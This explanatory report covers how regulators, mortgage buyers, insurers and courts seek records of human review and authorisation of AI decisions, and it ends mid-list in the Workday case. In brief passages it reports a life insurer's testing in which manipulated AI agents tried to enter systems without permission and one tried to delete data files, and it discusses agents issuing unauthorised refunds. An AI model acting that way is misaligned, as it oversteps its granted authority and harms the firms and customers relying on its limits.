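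Where a firm cannot explain a model well, the consultation lists compensating controls, including stricter limits on use, more testing and more human oversight. But an underwriter who cannot tell why a score is low gains little from reviewing more scores. Extra oversight helps if the underwriter has other evidence to check, such as payslips, and enough time to read it.

The FSB asks whether the people overseeing an AI system have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The question about incentive is unusual and important, because a lender that pays underwriters by the number of files they close gives them a reason to click "accept" however well trained they are. In its consultation, the FSB suggests rewarding the quality of oversight decisions, having staff who did not build a system monitor it, and recording who is responsible at each stage.

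It also suggests tracking how often people override the AI, and investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. To calculate those rates, a firm has to record each recommendation with the decision that followed, so a request about the whole programme can require records of individual decisions. A high approval rate doesn't show on its own whether reviewers checked the recommendations, so an investigator would also have to check some of the files for evidence of what they examined.

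### The industry's objection and the final report

Banks, insurers, technology firms and others replied to the consultation. FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists respondents including the American Bankers Association and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. GFMA, a trade association for large banks and securities firms, argued in its reply (2026) that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive.

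The worry is understandable, even though the FSB had already said it did not intend to set a standard. Examiners need something to compare a bank with, and a published example of what a large international bank does is convenient. A small lender with three AI tools could then have to explain why it uses a spreadsheet instead of a dedicated inventory system. Optional practices are also of limited use to an outsider who wants proof, though. Two lenders can both truthfully say they follow the FSB's optional practices, even if one can reconstruct last year's refusals and the other has only an inventory.

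The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the 12 practices remained voluntary, and the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. DIGIT also describes a case study of a large life insurer, which found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before relying on the agents, which is a good reason to test limits as well as write them down.

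Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also prefers examples to new rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and from its schemes for firms to test AI.

### Singapore and the American insurance commissioners

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by potential impact, complexity and how heavily it relies on the AI. The reliance rating is directly relevant to human review, because a lender that lets a score determine most lending decisions relies on it more than one whose underwriters often override it.

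Breaching the authority's guidelines carries no penalty, but how well a firm follows them can affect the authority's assessment of the firm's risk. Singaporean firms therefore have a reason to keep evidence, one that SR 26-2 does not give American banks. The FSB reports that Project MindForge, an industry consortium the authority convened in 2023, produced a toolkit for AI risk management in March 2026.

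In the United States, individual states supervise insurers, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in a state when its insurance department issues it. About half the states had issued it by 2025. Departments that issue the bulletin expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing AI systems, and use it to remind insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law.

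The bulletin also lists what an examiner may ask an insurer for, including the written programme and evidence that the insurer follows it, inventories of models, the sources and quality of the data, records of validation and testing, and the checks the insurer made before using a vendor's system. Where appropriate, an insurer's contracts should give it a right to audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

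The commissioners have since developed an evaluation tool made up of questionnaires, which about a dozen states agreed to pilot in 2026. Insurers report how many AI systems they use, how many of those affect consumers, how they govern their systems, how the high-risk ones work, and what data the systems use. The answers would help an examiner decide which insurers to look at more closely. But they describe systems and not individual decisions, so they would not show who refused a particular policyholder's claim.

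California's claims regulations are an older kind of rule, but they cover individual claims and require a more useful record than the newer AI questionnaires do. An insurer's file must contain the documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim, in enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct the events, their dates and the insurer's actions. The regulations do not mention AI, but they would still apply if a model recommended refusing the claim and an adjuster, the employee who assesses claims, followed the recommendation. On any ordinary reading, the recommendation pertains to the claim, and a file without it would leave out one of the events.

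### What mortgage buyers put in their contracts

Many American mortgage lenders are not banks, so SR 26-2 does not apply to them. But most want to sell loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, which both now have terms on AI. When a large bank sells loans to either company, its contract covers the generative AI tool it uses to extract income data, even though its supervisors' model guidance excludes that tool.

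Section 1302.8 of Freddie Mac's Guide sets out its terms for loans on single-family homes. Best Law Firms calls them the more prescriptive of the two sets, with detailed requirements on governance, audit and security. They apply to companies that make loans and to those that service them, collecting payments and dealing with arrears. Freddie Mac's *Servicing Updates* (2025), a bulletin of 10 December, announced the framework to servicers with the same start date of 3 March 2026.

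Section 1302.8 calls for written policies and a code of conduct, regular checks on AI systems, and audits tied to recognised security standards such as NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001. It also requires separation of duties, so that the people who benefit from an AI system are not the only ones who approve its risks. Complying with this requirement produces evidence about authority, because a lender needs a record of who wanted the system and who approved it, including at least one approver who does not benefit from it. For example, a head of sales whose bonus may depend on faster approvals could not be the only person to sign off the scoring model.

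Fannie Mae's letter LL-2026-04 took effect on 6 August 2026. *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a note by the law firm Cooley, describes it as building on Freddie Mac's earlier changes. The letter's April text required lenders to have policies on how they develop, use and maintain AI, with at least one named owner who reviews the policies every year. Lenders must tell staff whose work involves AI about the policies, and must hold vendors and subcontractors to terms at least as protective. In July, Fannie Mae issued a parallel letter to lenders that finance apartment buildings.

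The April text has no rule on separation of duties and no indemnity specific to AI. Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October 2026. Its index of notices, *Servicing Policy Communications*, gives the date but doesn't describe the change, so lenders that based their policies on the April text should check them against the current one.

Freddie Mac's terms contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Under it, the lender must cover all liabilities, losses and damages that arise from its use of AI. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* describes this as the most significant clause in the new guidance. Freddie Mac's *Multifamily Seller/Servicer Guide* (2025), which covers loans on apartment buildings, already listed an AI indemnification clause dated 12 December 2024. Fannie Mae's April letter has no such clause, but this protects lenders less than it might appear to, because Fannie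 Mae's general selling terms already include an indemnity for losses from a lender's breaches.

A lender that has agreed to indemnify another party for losses arising from AI has its own reason to keep a record of how each decision was made. Suppose a borrower defaults and the loan file turns out to have overstated the borrower's income. The loss arguably arose from AI if the extraction model misread a payslip, but not if an underwriter typed the wrong figure over a correct one, although the lender may still owe the money under some other term. A lender that kept only the final figure cannot show which happened, and would also have trouble recovering the loss from its vendor.

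### Credit agreements between companies

A bank that lends to an ordinary company can seek the company's AI records less directly, through the credit agreement. These agreements commonly require the borrower to keep proper books, comply with the law and let the lender inspect its records. Lawyers wrote these terms with accounts in mind, and whether they cover a model's log or an approval record depends on the wording. A bank worried about a borrower that runs its business through AI agents would do better to ask for those records by name.

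Mortgage lenders that aren't banks often fund their loans with short-term borrowing, called a warehouse line, until they can sell them. The bank providing the line usually accepts only loans that qualify for sale to a buyer such as Fannie Mae. A lender that breaches the buyer's AI terms could therefore put both the sale and its own funding at risk.

### When an outsider asks about one loan

Fannie Mae's letter mostly allows it to request information about the programme. But the letter also covers "such other information as Fannie Mae may require", which is broad enough to include the history of one loan. Fannie Mae could already get that history by selecting loans it had bought and asking for the complete files, and it can make a lender buy back a loan that did not meet its terms. Lenders must also recheck samples of their own closed loans, including the borrowers' income.

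TRUE, which sells document-extraction software to mortgage lenders, argues that lenders need a history for every extracted figure. According to National Mortgage Professional, TRUE wants lenders to be able to show where a figure came from, how it was independently validated, whether a user changed it, and how it entered the lender's main records. Fannie Mae's April text doesn't explicitly require any of these, and TRUE stands to gain from a strict reading. But a reviewer would need this information to settle the dispute over the misread payslip, and a lender can't reconstruct it later if its software overwrote the original figure.

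Loan buyers choose files to review from the loans they have bought, so their reviews leave out refused applications. A lender could keep excellent records of every mortgage it sells and poor records of the applications it declines, and the buyer would be unlikely to discover this by sampling.

In fair-lending examinations, bank examiners have long compared the files of refused applicants with those of similar accepted applicants, to see whether the bank treated people differently because of a characteristic such as race. They also look at overrides, in which an employee departs from what the score indicated. If underwriters had approved several applicants with low scores and recorded no reasons, the lender would find it hard to explain why it refused another applicant with an equally low score.

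## What insurers ask for before they cover AI

Supervisors and courts question insurers about the AI they use, but insurers also question the lenders, builders and law firms that use AI and buy cover from them. A buyer's evidence matters at three points. When a firm applies for a policy, it describes its controls, and a senior officer signs the answers. The policy then sets conditions and exclusions that determine which losses the insurer will pay for. After a loss, the insurer compares what happened with the application and the policy.

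If the refused mortgage applicant sued, the lender would probably claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy, which pays for financial harm from mistakes in a firm's services. Its commercial general liability policy would rarely help, because that mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and certain "personal and advertising" injuries such as defamation. Insurers are adding AI exclusions one policy type at a time, so a lender can lose cover under one policy and keep it under another.

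### What the application forms contain

Insurers' published application forms contain less about AI than brokers' accounts suggest. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), a June form for technology companies, has 38 numbered questions, none of which mentions AI. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) includes "AI generated content" among the boxes applicants can tick to describe their technology. At-Bay may still ask about AI separately, since its main form provides for supplementary questionnaires.

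Philadelphia Indemnity asks on one of its forms what percentage of a business's revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The form doesn't meaningfully define either term, and neither question concerns who reviews the output.

Some older questions about payments are more relevant to authorization. At-Bay asks whether at least two employees authorise and verify every transfer over $25,000 before it is sent. Chubb's *Technology E&O, Cyber and Privacy Insurance Short Form Application* (2016) required applicants to state whether wire transfers needed approval from more than one person. Insurers ask because fraudsters trick employees into sending money, but using an AI agent can also change a company's answer. If an agent prepares a $30,000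 supplier payment and one employee approves it, only one employee has authorised the transfer. A company where two employees used to do this might keep answering "yes" at each renewal without noticing that this is no longer true.

Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) reports that insurers now look for strong audit trails and for people who can override a model. In the same article, an executive at the insurer Westfield Specialty calls human review a "massive benefit", especially in areas such as medical triage and lending. The broker Gallagher reports that insurers are beginning to ask about AI governance when lawyers renew their professional liability cover. The owner of one English law firm told the Law Gazette that the number of AI questions on a renewal form was a surprise. The questions covered policies, risk plans and staff use of AI.

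These accounts are believable, but they don't show how much proof the insurers wanted. A law firm can send an insurer its written policy on checking AI output even if it has no record of anyone doing the checks.

### When an answer is false or impossible to prove

At-Bay's applicants agree that any misrepresentation, omission or concealment is grounds for rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed. American insurers usually have to show that the false answer mattered to their decision to offer cover, and in some states also that the applicant meant to deceive.

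Insurers have already gone to court over application answers about cybersecurity. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy that August.

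An answer on an insurance application can also become a continuing condition of coverage. In 2015 Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital operator it insured, after a breach of patient records. The policy excluded losses from a failure to maintain the security practices described in Cottage's application. The court dismissed the case because the policy required the parties to try to settle out of court first, so it never decided whether the exclusion applied.

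Neither dispute involved AI, and no court seems to have published a judgment yet on a false answer about human review of AI. But suppose the mortgage lender states in its insurance application that an underwriter reviews every refusal. After a group of applicants sues, the insurer gets the software's timestamps and finds that one underwriter accepted 300 refusals in ten minutes, or one every two seconds. The insurer could reasonably argue that nobody had reviewed them.

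The insurer generally has to prove misrepresentation, which would be harder if the lender kept no timestamps. The lender would still be exposed, for example if a former underwriter testified that everyone clicked "accept" without reading. Policies also commonly require the insured to cooperate with the insurer's investigation, which includes handing over relevant records.

Law360's article advises firms to agree on a definition of AI with the insurer, attach it to the application and date their answers. If a vendor won't disclose its use of AI, the firm should state that it asked and could not find out. A lender that followed this advice would have a dated record of the systems it had disclosed to the insurer, but it would still need other records to show what its own underwriters did.

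Evidence of review can matter even when the policy has no AI exclusion. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* reports that the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion, and that underwriters expect to cover claims where the firm used AI appropriately. Coverage is less certain if a lawyer files a brief citing invented cases and the court finds that nobody checked them adequately, because the insurer might argue that this was not a legal service. ALPS, which insures lawyers, warns that cover may depend on whether the lawyer's conduct meets the policy's definitions. A note of who checked each citation, and when, would help the firm answer the insurer's argument.

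### The wording and spread of AI exclusions

For years, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving it by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three of them.

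| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That would include a language model that reads payslips but probably not the lender's scoring model, although an insurer could argue that a score is a "response".

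Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were none in mid-2025, and that by July 2026 every state except Minnesota had at least one. Because the records are state-level, one insurer's exclusion can appear many times in the count. The count also misses most insurers outside the standard state-regulated market, whose exclusions may be broader.

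Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, points out in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it to anyone. The number of filings therefore doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions than ISO's. One insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever the user is. It includes all AI, not only generative AI, so it would apply to the scoring model as well as the payslip reader. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's review, finds absolute exclusions in policies covering directors, employment disputes and the managers of benefit plans. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook*, from a law firm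 that advises policyholders, quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and suggests that buyers try to negotiate such wording.

### Was it the person or the model?

American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of a loss. A contractor who used AI for only one estimate on a job could therefore lose cover for a later claim. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may also apply when a vendor or consultant used the AI. However, courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI allegations.

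Suppose a language model estimates how much steel a retaining wall needs, an engineer approves the figure and the wall collapses. If the engineer's file shows that she rejected the estimate and made her own calculation, the contractor can argue that the loss came from her mistake. If the file shows only the final figure and her approval, that argument is much harder to support.

Detailed records can also hurt the policyholder. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a full log of AI use may supply the proof. If a contractor has no log, the insurer has to guess whether AI was used. That gives firms a bad reason to keep poor records, although they would also lose any evidence that a person caused the loss. Exclusions such as Berkley's extend to "alleged" use, so they may apply simply because the person suing claims that AI was involved. Fenwick warns more generally that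 cover can depend on how the claimant words the lawsuit.

### The argument over broad exclusions

The best argument for excluding AI from coverage is that one fault can produce many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. Insurers have little loss history to price that risk with. *ISO Makes AI Excludable* (insuranceintel) adds that a change to one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at once, as a hurricane does, whereas ordinary liability insurance relies on claims being largely independent.

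John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and pointed to "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that where AI extends an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

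Marsh has an interest here, since its clients buy the policies. Doyle's point about limited claims supports both sides, because without claims insurers lack the data to set a price. Studer's argument is stronger, because an exclusion that depends on separating AI from other causes will produce disputes if the causes can't be separated. Lyons, who considers the exclusions rational, also expects such disputes. The worry about thousands of simultaneous claims might justify a cap on losses from a shared model, but it is a weaker reason to refuse cover for one contractor's bad estimate.

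Some insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re, for instance, defines AI for this purpose as any statistical model that produces an output or takes an autonomous action, a definition that would include both of the mortgage lender's models. But Trades Coverage found no standalone product for contractors in the standard regulated market that replaces the excluded cover.

### The evidence AIUC describes

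The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board on 22 July 2026. The response gives an unusually detailed account of the evidence AIUC thinks financial institutions should keep. It is advice rather than an insurance application, so AIUC may not require every item before selling cover.

For higher-risk uses, AIUC starts with the "operating envelope", which covers the tasks, users, data, tools and actions a firm has approved, along with transaction limits and rules on when a person must give approval. The firm would also record the versions of the model and its instructions, the agent's identity and permissions, how authority passes between agents, and where human approval is required. Someone independent of the developers would then test the whole system as the firm has set it up. AIUC argues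 that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular deployment is under control.

For each run, AIUC wants a record of inputs and outputs, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and their results, the permissions it used, any human approvals or overrides, and the consequences. It would treat the model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. Firms would also reassess the agent after a material change, such as a new model version, a new tool or a higher approval threshold. Otherwise, an insurer could be covering an agent quite different from the one the firm tested.

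AIUC's own certification standard, AIUC-1, requires less. The July 2026 release divides its controls into "shoulds" and optional "mays". Restricting an agent to approved tools, capping its transactions and logging its tool calls are "shoulds". Requiring human approval for sensitive actions, recording approval events and making logs tamper-evident are "mays". A company could apparently hold an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent whose logs don't show who approved its actions.

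### An unauthorised refund

In its response, AIUC examines the risk that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The aim is to keep the agent to approved tools and within its assigned authority and limits. For example, a retailer might limit its customer service agent to $200 per refund.

| Evidence | What it would show about the agent | What it would leave open |
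|---|---|---|
| Tool settings | It could call the refund tool but not the supplier payment tool | Whether the settings worked |
| Transaction limit | The retailer had set a $200 cap | Whether somebody changed the cap later |
| Tool-call records | It refunded $180 to a particular customer at 14:10 | Whether the retailer owed the money |
| Human approval, if the retailer uses it | A named employee allowed the refund | What the employee checked |
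| Independent test | Testers tried to obtain forbidden refunds, and how many attempts succeeded | Whether the agent has changed since |

If the agent pays out $900, these records can narrow down the cause. The retailer may never have applied the cap, the software may have failed to enforce it, or an employee may have raised it to $1,000 after the test. AIUC says changes to transaction authority should prompt a reassessment, so an insurer would want to know whether the retailer did one.

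It is harder to show that a $180 refund to someone who never bought anything was unauthorised. The agent used an approved tool and stayed below its cap, so the records would show that it acted within its limits. The retailer also needs a written rule on who qualifies for a refund and the sales record that the agent should have checked.

AIUC also wants the test report to include the pass mark, the faults the testers found, the repairs and the remaining risk. The retailer, not the tester, then decides whether to accept that risk. An insurer reading the report could see which weaknesses the retailer knew about before the loss.

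### A certifier that also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Outside auditors check the other controls, but AIUC accredits them, and the company seeking certification chooses its auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, reports criticism of this arrangement, including Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating, where bond issuers pay for their own ratings, a practice that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 crash.

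AIUC's founders reply that if they certify unsafe agents, AIUC will bear the insurance losses. This gives AIUC a reason to be careful that a rating agency lacks. But the strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays itself, since firms that underwrite insurance often pass much of the risk to others. It also depends on how many certified companies buy AIUC's insurance, because AIUC pays nothing when an agent it certified but didn't insure causes a loss.

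In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence. Zeltser advises buyers to treat the certificate as useful evidence and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. He notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its systems to put forward.

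Other sellers of AI cover ask for less evidence. Testudo, which sells generative AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's market, has promoted its policy as free of "invasive, time-consuming audits". Buyers may well prefer to skip audits, and so far there is little evidence that such audits would save more money than they cost.

### Do better records lower premiums or losses?

No insurer seems to have published figures showing that firms with better AI records pay lower premiums or suffer smaller losses. The Westfield executive's praise for human review is a professional opinion, and AIUC's submission does not compare the losses of certified and uncertified agents.

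Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cybersecurity control would have helped. No such control applied in 329 of them, and in the other 28 the controls would have helped only partly. She points out that these controls can't establish whether an AI decision was within authority. Her findings are a reason to look for other controls, but they don't show that authorization records would have prevented the incidents. The incidents came from press and database reports, not insurance claims, and Kenneally's company sells the kind of evidence that her results suggest insurers need.

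Cyber insurance offers a model for a better study. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared organisations' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims, and found that organisations with certain controls had fewer incidents. An insurer could do the same with AI approval records once it has enough claims. Careful firms probably keep better records and also make fewer mistakes, so the insurer would have to allow for that. It would also need to count losses separately from payouts, because good records can reduce payouts without reducing losses, by helping the insurer prove that an exclusion applies.

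## What courts ask for and what happens when records are missing

A claimant can win a lawsuit over an AI system's mistake even if nobody can show who authorized what the system did. Courts often hold an organization responsible for its software simply because the organization chose to use it. An authorization record matters more when the dispute is about who or what made a decision, such as whether a doctor or a model denied coverage for a patient's care.

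### Liability without a trail

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

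Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not need to know which version was running or who had approved the chatbot's answers. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would suit many cases in which a company's software misinforms a customer.

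American contract law reached a similar position before modern AI existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 500 laptops when its limit was 50. The seller has to connect the order to the company, but doesn't have to show that an employee approved it. The company would probably need its own records for other purposes, such as recovering the money from the vendor that built the agent.

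Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), however, the claimant lost because no human had made a decision. The Australian Taxation Office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter stating that a lump sum would clear his tax debt, including interest. He paid it, and the office later demanded more interest. An officer had entered information into a system that produced the letter from a template, and had not seen the letter before it went out. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter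 was only the expression.

Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot said, but the tax office was not held to its letter, because the legal claims were different. Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless, while Pintarich had to show that an official had used a power that Parliament gave to officials. A note on the file that the officer had decided to waive the interest would probably have changed the result in Pintarich's case. Justice Kerr, dissenting, warned that the law has to keep up with automated decisions. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision.

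Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that AI agents create a "legal attribution gap". They write that technical protocols can show that a system gave an agent access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They want each agent registered to an identified legal person. *Moffatt* is poor evidence for this gap, because one company ran the chatbot on its own website and the customer knew whom to sue. Their argument is more convincing when agents from several companies together cause a loss and each company holds part of the log.

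### UnitedHealth and the promise of a physician

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse post-hospital care, such as time in a nursing facility. The company disputes this. According to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's services business, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations.

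The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they did, a question about authority that the court can consider without an AI statute.

The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Lion Specialty's *The Six-Line Silent AI Audit*, an insurance broker's newsletter, repeats the 90% figure as fact, but no court has found it to be correct. Even if it is, people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for all denials.

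UnitedHealth asked to limit the start of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in September 2025. It then went through the plaintiffs' requests in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, dated 9 March 2026.

| Records sought | Ruling | What they could show |
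|---|---|---|
| Policies and staff training since January 2017 | Ordered | Whether the work changed when the tool arrived in 2019 |
| The design, purpose and approval of nH Predict | Ordered | Whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgement |
| Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines | Refused | How the tool calculates |
| Pay, evaluation and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Ordered | Whether staff had reasons to follow the tool |
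| Papers and members of the AI Review Board | Ordered | Who oversaw the tool, and what they knew |
| Projected savings from buying naviHealth, which ran the tool | Ordered | Whether the company expected more refusals |

The plaintiffs got the records about people but were refused the code. A coordinator's performance targets are apparently more useful to a court than the code for determining whether a doctor or a tool made the decision. The plaintiffs also asked for the names of all employees involved in issuing the notices that ended coverage. UnitedHealth had named only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. The court called that insufficient, though it accepted that a full list would include thousands of people.

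In the order, the judge explained why older records were relevant by citing a US Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge made no finding that the tool caused the increase.

The case is still some way from trial. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose experts in support of a class action. In August, the plaintiffs objected to UnitedHealth adding a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). That defence, the filed-rate doctrine, can bar damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

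### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis code and flags claims that don't match the insurer's coverage policy. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that PxDx made the decisions and doctors rubber-stamped them. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. It also alleges that they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The complaint takes these figures from a March 2023 ProPublica investigation based on internal Cigna documents.

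Cigna disputes the figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarised its case, the company called the allegation "inaccurate" and said it does not support the plaintiffs' claims. Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims and sends doubtful ones to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, then approve the denial if they agree. It says they can do this efficiently because the policies already set out when a service is necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx on some claims from two of the plaintiffs that it later denied.

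The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could also come from a doctor who spends five minutes on a batch of 250 similar claims and then approves them all. A record of what each doctor opened, and for how long, would show whether that happened. But nobody can read a patient's medical file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna's own description of the review mentions codes and policies, not full medical records. The dispute is therefore partly legal. The plaintiffs rely on policy wording that promises a decision "by a Medical Director" and on a California statute that they say requires licensed physicians to judge medical necessity, but a court could decide that checking the codes was enough.

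In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed the claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interests) to proceed. The judge also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs from the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted that they lacked standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors. To sue over an automated process, a patient may first have to show that the process handled their claim, and the insurer holds that record.

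A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August removed another plaintiff by agreement, leaving two. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class, with the last reply due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. The court has not decided how long the doctors spent or whether their review was adequate.

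### Workday and records that belong to its customers

Workday sells recruitment software to employers, who can switch on features that compare applicants with a job. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over forty allege that these features discriminate by age, and Mobley also alleges discrimination by race and disability. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the other four applicants' account that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers "maintain full control".

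In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was legally its customers' "agent", meaning that it acted on their behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The plaintiffs still have to prove that employers did so.

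In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. The plaintiffs have had trouble getting records that would help:

- They asked for data on the race, age and other group membership of the people in the data set Workday used to check its models for bias. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order, accepted Workday's statement that "no such data exists".
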